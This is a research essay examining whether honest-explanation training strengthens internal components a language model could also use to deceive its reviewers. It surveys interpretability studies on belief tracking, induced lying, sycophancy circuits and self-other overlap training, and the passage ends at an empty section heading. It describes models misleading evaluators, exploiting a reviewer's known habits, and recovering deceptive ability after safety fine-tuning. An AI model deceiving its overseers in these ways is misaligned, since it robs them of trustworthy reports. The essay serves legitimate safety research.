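In the three-answer example, evaluator-modeling was a single weight, s, that honest and deceptive explanations were both assumed to use. In a real network, it involves several steps. To explain the billing repair well, a model has to track what the reviewer has seen (perhaps the changed line but not the program running), infer what she believes about the bug, predict what she will check or accept, and choose its words accordingly. The model might use the same internal parts for some of these steps in both honest and deceptive explanations, and different parts for others.

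The clearest findings are about how models represent what someone has seen and believes. They come from short stories about invented characters, so applying them to a model writing for an evaluator requires a further inference.

### What would show that a part is shared

As a network reads, it computes a list of numbers for each word, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. Attention heads are units within each layer that carry information from one word to another. Researchers study these parts with four main methods:

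- Probing trains a simple classifier to read a fact, such as what a character believes, from the activations.
- Activation patching replaces some activations with those from a different text to see how the output changes.
- Ablation switches a part off.
- Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction.

A probe doesn't change the network's computation, so it cannot show whether the network uses the fact. If a prompt mentions that the reviewer has not run the program, a probe might read this from the same attention head when the model explains honestly and when it deceives, just because the prompt contains it, even if the deceptive explanation does not depend on that head. To show that the model uses the head in both cases, researchers have to intervene on it and change both explanations in the way its supposed role predicts. If they make the head indicate that the reviewer has run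 the program, the honest explanation should stop telling her what happens when it runs, and the deceptive one should stop claiming a result that she would know to be false.

The experiment that establishes sharing could also estimate how heavily deception relies on the shared part, by comparing the sizes of the two changes. In the three-answer example, lowering s reduces the log-odds of the tailored honest answer against the untailored one by the same amount, and reduces those of the tailored deceptive answer by c times that amount. If an intervention on a real network reduced them by 0.5 and 1.0 respectively, c would be about 2.

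Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that GPT2-Medium, a small language model, uses many of the same attention heads for two harmless tasks. In one, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the other, the model reads a list of three colored objects and has to give the color of one of them. The researchers patched activations to find which heads affected the answer directly, then which heads affected those, and so on backwards. When they kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage, 25 of the 32 heads in the color circuit were also in the name circuit.

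The circuits differed mainly in how they chose the word to copy. In the name task, certain heads suppress the name that appears twice. The same heads are active in the color task, but they spread their suppression over all the colors, so they do not help. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the color circuit work more like the name circuit, which raised accuracy on the color task from 49.6% to 93.7%. A network can therefore use a component well in one task and largely fail to use it in another where it would help.

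Reuse of this kind is not guaranteed. Merullo and colleagues point out that a circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in GPT2-Small. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that researchers should assume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting. The paper also notes that the two tasks it compared both required a yes or no, so the heads they shared might weigh evidence or might only help produce the answer.

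Honest and deceptive explanations of the same repair both require reading code and writing about it, so almost any damage to the network would worsen both. A convincing experiment needs a control task that involves similar reading and writing but doesn't require modeling anyone's beliefs, such as summarizing the code change. The intervention should affect this task much less than it affects the explanations.

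### Tracking what someone has seen and believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs in the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk, and trained probes to read from each attention head whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

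Many heads carried the first kind of information. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Some heads carried both kinds of information, so a probe could tell from a single head whether Noor's belief matched the facts. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) repeated this kind of probing in LLaVA-Next-Video, which also processes video, and found many heads from which a probe could read a character's beliefs.

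To test whether Mistral used this information, Zhu and colleagues steered the heads toward the pattern for "Noor believes it, and it is false". Accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while steering in random directions had no effect. Accuracy on stories where the character saw everything fell from 95% to 85%, so steering may have merely biased the model toward one answer. But the share of scenarios in which Mistral answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%, which bias alone cannot explain. Bias may explain most of the improvement in a second model, DeepSeek-7B, where accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74% but the share with both versions correct rose only from 37% to 38%.

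Steering shows that the heads matter but reveals little about how the network works out what a character believes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps in a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the test stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The paper found that the network gives each character, container and drink a marker for its order of appearance, and stores the character's and container's markers with the drink that belongs to them. To answer the question, the network uses the markers to look back and find the right drink.

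They tested this by patching in activations from a second story. Suppose the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The second story mentions tea first, and the right answer is tea. When the researchers patched the activations at the last word of the prompt in layers after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. That patch might only have copied the answer across. But when they patched layers 34 to 52 instead, the model answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either story. The patched activations had evidently carried the instruction to fetch the first drink, and the network had applied it to the first story.

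The finding most relevant to evaluators comes from stories that state whether one character can see another. If Bob can't see what Carla does, the correct answer about what he believes her container holds is "unknown". When Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from a story where Bob could see her, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the sentence about who can see whom had this effect in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer had it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. This pattern would be expected if the network creates a marker for the visibility sentence and then looks back to that sentence to retrieve what Bob could have learned.

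A similar mechanism would help a model track what the reviewer knows. If a prompt mentioned that she had read the test log, the network could look back to that sentence to infer what she already knew. But the experiments used only stories about which the model had answered questions correctly, and the stories stated explicitly who could see whom. A real reviewer's knowledge is seldom stated so clearly, and a model might infer it by other means.

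### Belief tracking and ordinary reading

The part of the network that tracks beliefs may also do many things unrelated to people. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched for the weights behind theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. They estimated how much changing each weight would increase the model's errors on belief questions. They excluded the weights that mattered most for predicting ordinary text, then set the most sensitive of the remaining weights to an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced its scores on belief questions, while random changes did not.

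Further tests suggested that these weights serve a more general purpose than social reasoning. The altered models also became worse at copying out long passages, and most of them lost accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way attention uses the positions of words. In Jamba-1.5-Mini, a model that handles position differently, they found no set of weights that had the same effect, and its belief scores even improved. The weights seem to help a network track positions in a text. Damaging them lowers scores on belief questions because answering those questions requires keeping track of which character did what, and when.

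Weights that every task uses would easily pass a careless test for sharing, because altering them would probably spoil honest and deceptive explanations alike. The sharing would be real, but if deception relied only on such weights, rewarding honest explanations would strengthen it no more than rewarding correct arithmetic would. The objection from shared parts is distinctive only if honest and deceptive explanations share a part used specifically to model what other people know and believe.

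The mechanism that Prakash and colleagues discovered is partly general and partly specialized. Looking back to a stored marker is a general technique, and they note that earlier researchers found similar markers in models that were simply keeping track of objects. The lookup that depends on who can see whom is more specialized, so it would make a better target for an experiment on deception than the weights Wu and colleagues identified.

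### From beliefs to actions and words

A deceiver gains little from inferring what someone believes without predicting how they will act on it. Zhu and colleagues provide evidence that these two steps share parts. They asked models both what a character believed and what the character would do next. Steering Mistral with the pattern they had found for beliefs raised its accuracy in predicting the actions of characters with false beliefs from 30% to 40%, while steering with a pattern found for actions raised it to 41%. When the model had to infer a belief from an action, steering with the belief pattern raised accuracy from 22% to 38%, though accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%.

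Here one intervention changes performance on several tasks, as the standard for sharing requires, but all of the tasks are honest. Predicting what Noor will do with a pitcher is also much simpler than predicting whether an explanation will satisfy a reviewer, which depends on the reviewer's standards, suspicions and available time.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models that can state what another person thinks do not always act accordingly. A model might correctly report that a reviewer has never seen the program run and then write an explanation that assumes she has. The circuits that answer questions about what someone thinks may therefore differ from those that adjust an explanation to its reader, even when the model is honest in both cases.

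Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, designed a test in which models had to represent what they and others knew and act on it strategically, instead of describing it. Some models that reason in writing before they answer succeeded, and when Ackerman examined how they did so, he found that they readily used strategic deception. Performance on tasks about others fell when the models had more to keep track of, which suggests something like a limited working memory. If honest explanation and deception both drew on this memory, that would be one form of sharing, but the experiments measured behaviour and could not identify the internal parts involved.

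### Do better belief trackers deceive more successfully?

Before these studies, researchers had compared how well different models understood false beliefs and how well they created them. Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave ten models the two kinds of task in closely matched forms. In the first, the model reads that someone has pointed a visitor to the wrong room for a valuable object, and has to say where the visitor will look. In the second, the model reads that a burglar is asking which room holds the object and that it wants to prevent the theft, and has to choose a room to recommend.

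GPT-4 correctly predicted where the mistaken visitor would search in 99% of cases and misdirected the burglar in 98%. ChatGPT did so in 99% and 90% of cases, respectively. Older models such as GPT-2 XL chose between the rooms roughly at random. Across the ten models, the correlation between understanding false beliefs and deceiving was 0.61 for tasks with rooms and 0.67 for similar tasks with mislabelled boxes.

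Hagendorff warned against relying on correlations from so few models. A more basic problem is that newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so two abilities can improve together across models without relying on any of the same internal parts. Also, in the burglar task, a model only has to name the room that doesn't hold the object, which it could learn to do from crime stories without representing the burglar's beliefs.

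*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) shows how easily a general ability can produce such a correlation. Models sent a message about their next move in a game and then moved. In one game, Matching Pennies, the players' interests were opposed, so a false message could help a player win. The study measured how much more often a model's move contradicted its message in this game than in games where deception had no purpose. It then compared this difference with the model's scores on two parts of a reasoning benchmark. Some of the correlations were significant and others were not. One part of the benchmark tested causal understanding, so belief tracking is not the only ability whose scores rise with deception.

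*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a continuing disagreement among researchers about what the belief tasks measure. GPT-4 matched people on one collection of these tasks, but many of them had probably appeared in its training text. On forty newly written tasks, it did about as well as six-year-old children. In one familiar story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognize that the person would see the popcorn. Later researchers removed many such errors by stating what follows from transparency. The model had apparently lacked knowledge about transparent bags, and its ability to represent beliefs may have been sound.

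These uncertainties matter if belief tasks are used to judge how well a model could deceive, as Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) propose in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. They tested models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI on stories of increasing difficulty, the hardest of which required taking the perspective of a character whom another was deceiving. Accuracy fell as the tasks became harder, and they concluded that none of the models could yet scheme. This conclusion assumes that deception depends on the ability their stories measure. They caution that an ability to reason about characters may not carry over to dealing with a user. A model might also do badly on their stories but mislead a user quite well.

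### Looking inside models that lie

Experiments on lying models can test for shared parts more directly, but only if the lies depend on what the listener will believe, and many do not. A model told to name the wrong capital of Australia, like the one trained to say that the sky is green, need not consider the listener, so its lies could not show whether parts are shared. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) proposes several causal tests for claims about deception and applies them to two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One test is whether the prospect of misleading the recipient contributed to the model's preference for the false answer. Another is whether the aim of misleading came from the model or from its instructions. An experiment on shared parts would need a deceptive task that passes at least the first of these tests.

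Some evidence suggests that lies use parts of a model that true answers do not. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) switched off components of a model at the fixed formatting markers between the user's question and the model's answer. When the model had been told to lie, this made it tell the truth again. The researchers did not find the same pattern when they had told it to be truthful. The model seems to prepare the lie at those markers.

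This is consistent with the objection from shared parts. A component that turns a true answer into a false one resembles a_d in the three-answer example, and switching it off would leave any shared model of the listener in place.

The same applies to *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), which studied models acting as agents on longer tasks. The researchers could predict from a model's activations whether it would behave honestly or deceptively, well before it did either, and the predictions improved as the task went on. Steering those activations made honest behaviour more common. But the researchers had looked for differences between honest and deceptive runs, so they would have missed any part that works equally in both, however important it was.

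*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) searched instead for overlap between lying and sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. The researchers ranked attention heads by their importance to each task, using prompts with no content in common so that shared names or topics could not create a false match. They then intervened on the overlapping heads and described a single circuit that serves both tasks. This study is the closest of these to the required design because it looks for the same heads in two tasks and intervenes on them.

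However, its two tasks are the wrong pair for this question. The paper uses "lying" to mean a signal that separates true statements from false ones, and makes no claim about intent. The sycophancy prompts contrast users whose opinions are wrong with users whose opinions are right. Heads that only detect false statements would therefore be important in both tasks. Such heads would probably also help an honest model, which has to detect a user's mistake before correcting it, but they track whether a claim is true, not what the listener knows or will accept. The paper also examines instructed lies and opinions on matters without a factual answer, but none of these tasks requires an honest explanation fitted to a particular reader.

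The belief-tracking studies, by contrast, intervene on parts that represent what someone else knows, but only in tasks where the model answers honestly. Researchers could combine the two approaches by having a model write to the reviewer twice, once with an honest purpose and once with a deceptive one, and each time patching the lookup that Prakash and colleagues found for who can see whom. If both messages changed to fit what the reviewer now appeared to have seen, and a summary of the code did not, that would establish a shared component for at least one step of evaluator-modeling.

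### Self-other overlap as a test of separability

Another approach is to train deception out of an AI system and test which other abilities it loses. If honest and deceptive answers rely on the same model of other people, removing that model should also damage performance on honest tasks that require taking another person's perspective. *AI Deception* (2025), a large survey, makes a sweeping claim of this kind, that deception cannot be removed from a capable system without damaging its core intelligence.

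In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried a method inspired by empathy research, which suggests that people who lie less and help more represent themselves and others more similarly. In their version of Hagendorff's burglar story, the model itself wants to steal the expensive object, and a burglar named Bob asks where it is. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

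For training, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for who wanted to steal an object. In one, the model wants to steal it and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. The researchers ran both prompts through the network, measured the difference between the activations of one layer's attention heads, and adjusted the weights to reduce that difference. The training never rewarded honest answers or penalized deceptive ones.

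They did this five times with each of three models and tested every trained version on 250 new variants of the story. They also tested the models on two less similar stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room, and on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation scored out of ten. They used another story, Perspectives, to check whether the model could still tell its own view from Bob's. In it, the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks the object is.

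| Before → after training | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, main story | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Deceptive answers, treasure hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Deceptive answers, escape room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.26 → 7.3 | 8.81 → 8.4 | 8.96 → 8.5 |
| Correct answers, Perspectives | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 95.2% |

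Asking the untrained models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect, but the training greatly reduced deception in the main story and lowered the two larger models' MT-Bench scores by only about half a point. At least in these stories, deception was less closely tied to general ability than the survey claims. The reduction generalized well to new stories in the larger models but poorly in Mistral, which still deceived in nearly every treasure hunt.

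It is less clear that greater overlap caused the honesty. In Gemma, the researchers first measured the difference between self and other across the MLP layers, which process each word separately, and found that training had not changed it on average. They then measured it across the attention layers and found a reduction. A simpler explanation would also fit the main story. When the model advises itself on where to find an object, the natural suggestion is the room where the object is. Making the activations for Bob resemble those for the model could therefore teach it to name that room to anyone who asks, whatever it represents about Bob's beliefs.

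The Perspectives result has a similar weakness. All three models answered every question correctly before training, so the test was probably too easy to reveal moderate damage. The story also states where Bob saw the object, so a model could answer by repeating that location. The largest model's decline to 95.2% may reflect some damage to perspective-taking, but confirming this would require a harder test.

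A second experiment by Carauleanu and colleagues illustrates why overlap may be a poor goal for a model that explains things. Two very small networks controlled a blue and a red agent on a two-dimensional plane with a real goal and a fake one. Only the blue agent could tell the goals apart, and the red agent tended to follow it. In one version, the researchers rewarded the blue agent when the red agent approached the fake goal, so the blue agent learned to lead it there first. In the other version, the blue agent had no reason to mislead and went straight to the real goal.

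The blue agent's activations with the red agent in view and out of view differed less when the blue agent was honest than when it was deceptive. With at least 500 episodes of data, this difference identified the deceptive agent every time. Training the deceptive agent to reduce the difference also made it behave much like the honest one, although it was still rewarded for deception. But the honest agent in this environment could ignore the red agent, whereas an honest model explaining a repair has to respond to the reviewer. By this measure, a model that carefully tailored its honest explanations might look more like the deceptive agent than the honest one.

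Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their text scenarios are simple and that they have not tested models that conceal their aims over long periods. Their results also leave open two explanations that matter for the question of shared parts. The training may have damaged something that only deception uses, or the model may still have all the parts it needs to deceive Bob, including the ones it uses to say where he thinks an object is, but no longer choose the deceptive answer. In the three-answer example, the second explanation would mean that training lowered a_d and left s unchanged. One could distinguish the two by explicitly telling the trained models to mislead Bob and measuring how well their lies fit what he has seen. If the lies fit as well as before, the training would have changed the disposition to deceive and left the capacity intact. If they fit less well while the models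 still did well on harder tests of perspective, deception would have to depend on parts that honest perspective-taking does not need.

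## Whether training strengthens existing parts or only redirects them

Even if honest and deceptive explanations share a component that tracks what the reviewer has seen, rewarding honest explanations would not necessarily make that component more accurate. In the three-answer example, raising s made tailored answers more frequent but did not make each one fit the reviewer any better. The objection from shared parts is more serious if training also improves the fit.

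An update could affect an ability that the network already has in at least three ways:

- **Strengthening** makes the circuit itself more accurate, so the model predicts the reviewer's beliefs better whenever it uses the circuit.
- **Redirecting** changes when the network uses the circuit. The predictions are no better, but they shape more of the model's answers.
- **Wrapping** adds a thin layer of control over an unchanged circuit. For example, it might block misleading explanations while leaving intact everything the model needs to write them.

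To distinguish these effects, researchers could tell a model to mislead the reviewer about a failed repair, before and after training it on honest explanations. They would give it examples and many attempts to elicit its best lies. If training strengthened the existing parts, the best lies should become more convincing. If it only redirected those parts, the best lies should stay the same, but the lies the model writes without examples or repeated attempts should improve because it tailors more of them to the reader. If training wrapped those parts, the model may refuse or lie badly, but a little retraining should restore lies as good as the old ones. One training run could have all three effects on different parts of the network.

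### Early studies of fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found a clear case of strengthening. They gave the language model Llama-7B lists of what was in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and asked what one of the boxes contained. The model was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, an unrelated task, were right 82% of the time.

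The researchers identified 72 attention heads in the original model that could match its accuracy on their own. In the arithmetic models, the same 72 heads alone reached 73% and 72% accuracy. The researchers then took the heads that fetch the object's name and replaced their outputs in the original model with their outputs from an arithmetic model. This change alone raised the original model's accuracy to the level of the arithmetic models.

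The objection depends on a similar effect, in which practice at one task improves a circuit that another task uses. But the arithmetic models also began using new heads, for a total of about 175. A third version, fine-tuned on people's conversations with a chatbot, scored only 67%, and conversations are closer than arithmetic to explaining a repair. All three versions learned from supplied text rather than from rewards.

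Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found wrapping in small networks. One network learned to count how often a letter appeared in a string, and that letter was almost always a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. Counting the a's and adding one gave the right answer, and the network seems to have learned to do this. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons made it count a's again.

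Jain and colleagues also trained models to write simple stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories contained a twist, the same share as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, twists appeared in 56% of the first model's stories and 31% of the control's, and after 300 steps in 69% and 44%. The first model had evidently kept much of what it needed to write twists. The researchers warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose. If honest training only put a wrapper around the ability to deceive, later training could restore that ability in the same way.

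Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found vectors in the MLP layers of GPT2-medium that make insults and obscenities more likely. They then used DPO to train the model on 24,576 preference pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. Its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors barely changed. Instead, small adjustments across many layers had shifted the activations so that they triggered these vectors less. When the researchers made the weights that trigger seven of these vectors ten times larger, the trained model's toxicity rose to 0.458.

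This account of how DPO works is incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) set the toxic neurons in several pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the fall came from elsewhere in the network. However, the toxic vectors survived the training, and amplifying them still produced toxic text.

A model can write harmless text without using these toxic vectors, but it needs to model the reviewer to give honest explanations. A network that bypassed evaluator-modeling would explain repairs less well and lose reward. Training against deception is therefore more likely to leave evaluator-modeling in use and change what the model does with it.

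### What reinforcement learning changes inside a network

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a network's weights almost untouched. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training with several reinforcement-learning and preference-training methods. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, kept 86% of its weights unchanged. In two cases the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, and each time they got almost the same model.

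We can't tell from the small number of changed weights whether reinforcement learning made an existing circuit more accurate or only led the network to use it more. The changes were few, but they lay in nearly every part of the network, and Lee and colleagues had already shown that tiny changes can halve a model's toxicity.

Measurements of activity have the same limitation. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimated how strongly connections inside a network influenced its answers to mathematics and programming problems. After reinforcement learning, this influence was stronger and more evenly spread in all twelve comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, GRPO raised the average influence from 0.00098 to 0.00170. On short-answer tasks, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that influence became more concentrated in all ten of its GRPO comparisons, though it cautions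 that rewards varied little on these tasks, which gave the training little to learn from. Stronger influence could come from a better circuit or from heavier reliance on the same one. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that a trained model shares most of its internal features (the patterns of activation it uses to represent things) with the model it started from, which is consistent with both explanations.

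We can learn more from interventions, such as those in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026). Gupta and Gupta studied whether a model follows a supplied text when the text contradicts what it has memorized. They trained nine versions of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using GRPO, supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Before this training, they compared the model's activations when it followed the text with those when it followed its memory, and used the difference as a steering direction.

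DPO had the largest effect, raising the share of answers that followed the text from 59% to 96% on questions like those in its training data. Subtracting the direction from the DPO-trained model removed most of its measured gain, though the model also more often gave neither answer. Adding the direction to the model as it was before DPO reproduced 35% of the gain and passed all the researchers' checks for side effects. In every version the researchers examined, at least seven of the eight most important attention heads had also been among the top eight before training. The model had already been instruction-tuned by then, so these parts may not have formed during pretraining.

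GRPO hardly changed how often the model followed the text over its memory. Rewarding correct answers to ordinary questions raised the rewarded score from 0.44 to 0.56, but the share of answers that followed the text rose by an average of only 0.6 percentage points across four runs. Even in the single run that rewarded the model directly for following the contradictory text, the share rose by less than one point. Gupta and Gupta limit this result to their own GRPO recipes, because other researchers have improved the same ability with rewards designed for it. Still, rewarding one ability does not automatically improve a closely related one, contrary to what a careless version of the objection from shared parts would predict.

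The closest evidence on evaluator-modeling comes from models that give in to a user's opinion. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as "I think the answer is B," and counted how often models switched from the right answer to the one the cue suggested. In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to their state without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, across four kinds of cue.

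Most of the pretrained models already followed cues in plain text. In chat format they seldom answered correctly, so there were few right answers that a cue could change to wrong ones. The researchers fine-tuned one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. It then followed cues in chat at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. In a separate test, they copied some of the weights of the important heads from pretrained models into the finished assistants. This barely changed how often the assistants followed cues. Assistant training apparently caused an existing circuit to operate in chat format too, as we would expect if training redirects existing parts.

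Cues also had a stronger effect just after the last stage of training than just before it in 12 of 13 comparisons. This stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers by rules that a program can check. In two of the models, giving each version the other's attention patterns in six middle layers moved its response to suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's. Attention patterns determine which words a network draws information from, so training seems to have changed how much weight the network gave to the user's opinion. The experiment doesn't show that the network became better at working out opinions, because the user stated them outright.

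This outcome depends on the training recipe. Meta's own assistant, built on the same pretrained Llama model, was less susceptible to cues than the version that went through this final stage. In plain text, post-training as a whole made four of the six models less likely to give in.

The mechanism also helps the model use correct suggestions. When the researchers cut Gemma-2-2b's attention to the cue to a tenth, they removed 75% of the extra errors that wrong suggestions caused, but also 76% of the extra accuracy that correct ones brought. The model thus relies on much the same attention whether the user is right or wrong. Following a suggestion is not necessarily deception, since the model may simply be deferring to the user, but developers who tried to weaken a part shared by honest and deceptive explanations could face a similar trade-off.

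### New ability or easier sampling

Researchers who train models on mathematics and programming disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes existing ability easier to sample. They can investigate this with a measure called pass@k, in which a model makes many attempts (k) at each problem and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

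Suppose a model attempts two problems, A and B, before and after reinforcement learning. The figures are invented.

| | Success per attempt, A | Success per attempt, B | Average solved with 1 attempt | Average solved with 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 3% | 93% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does much better, because training has made the solution to A far easier to sample. With 200 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves A and solves B 87% of the time, while the trained model never solves B.

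Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that training with verifiable rewards generally redirects existing abilities. They found that the base model could already produce the reasoning that trained models used, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

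Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can produce new ability, especially if it runs longer or presents problems in a better order. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found qualitatively new behaviour. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum can enable a model to do things its base model could not.

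Pass@k alone cannot settle the question, because it can overstate or understate what the untrained model can do. If a problem has 100 equally plausible answers, a model that guesses will be right 1% of the time, so 200 attempts would include a correct guess 87% of the time. The untrained model's success on problem B could therefore be luck. Conversely, a model that can solve a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 200 attempts 82% of the time. If training made it solve that problem reliably, the ability would look new even though the untrained model could occasionally solve the problem.

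Training could make deception more dangerous just by making convincing lies more likely. A model that misleads a reviewer usually gets one attempt, and a clumsy lie may make her suspicious of everything afterward. If training raised the success rate of a single lie from 5% to 80%, she would be in much greater danger, even if the model could already have written those lies. Evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new ability would therefore be only partly reassuring.

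### How much honest training could add to evaluator-modeling

The more of a model's evaluator-modeling comes from pretraining, the less training on honest answers can add. The story of Linda and David suggests that pretraining supplies a good deal of it, as does the fact that some pretrained models already follow a user's cues. The belief-tracking circuits are weaker evidence, because researchers found them in instruction-tuned models.

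Training that directly rewards reasoning about beliefs can still produce large gains. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for correct answers to questions about the characters in stories. Its accuracy on the OpenToM benchmark rose from 46% to 89%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, accuracy rose from 46% to 88%. The model had to reason in writing before it answered, and without this step reinforcement learning reached only 79% overall.

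These gains don't establish how much of the ability was new. The untrained model may already have had it but used it unreliably. Zhong and colleagues didn't rule this out, because they did not compare the two models over many attempts in these tests. They also found that simple tricks could solve many belief benchmarks. On one, always answering with the object's location at the moment a particular character left the scene gave up to 99% accuracy on the supposedly hardest questions. When they trained the 7B model on a different dataset with shortcuts, its accuracy on that dataset rose from 62% to 94%, but its accuracy on a second benchmark fell from 44% to 35%. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) likewise concluded that what a small model learned from this kind of reward did not generalize.

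Rewards for honest explanations would probably teach a model less about beliefs than the questions in Zhong and colleagues' training, which usually required working out what a character believed. A reviewer's score also depends on whether the repair works, how clear the writing is and how long the explanation is, so it is a much weaker signal of whether the model predicted the reviewer's beliefs correctly. Smaller models have more room to improve, but if a model already tracks beliefs well, honesty training seems likely to add little to the best deception it could produce, while making it track beliefs in more of its answers.

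Facts about a particular evaluator are an exception. Pretraining can teach a model that reviewers are often busy, but not that this reviewer never runs the program or always looks for a passing test. A model could learn these habits from the reviewer's ratings, even if it gave only honest explanations. It would then deceive that reviewer more effectively without becoming better at modeling people in general. The knowledge might be of little use against a reviewer with different habits.

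No published study appears to directly measure how well a model can deceive before and after training on honest explanations. Comparisons between generations of models, such as Hagendorff's, cannot substitute for one. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that it is still unclear whether GPT-4 was better at deception than older models because of its size, its training data or methods such as human feedback.

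Researchers could run such a study on existing open models. They would train one copy of a model to explain its code repairs honestly, and another on the same repairs but rewarded only for working code. They would then tell both copies and the original model to mislead reviewers about failed repairs, and record how often a single lie succeeded and how good the best of 200 lies was. If honesty training improved single lies but not the best ones, it would have made an existing capacity easier to use. If the best lies also improved, and did so against reviewers the model had never encountered in training, the capacity itself would have grown.

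## Experiments in which cheating or lying rises although it is never rewarded

Researchers have more often measured how inclined their subjects are to deceive than how well they can do it. To measure ability, they could tell trained and untrained models to mislead a reviewer and compare the results. Instead, they usually train a model, or teach a child, something other than cheating or lying, and then count how often the model or child cheats or lies. A rise in cheating or lying could mean that the training strengthened a component that good and bad behaviour share. But the training may also have rewarded the bad behaviour by accident, or taught it in a way that doesn't involve shared components. Experiments on coding models, young children and political chatbots differ greatly in how well they rule out these other explanations.

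### Training on honest solutions alone

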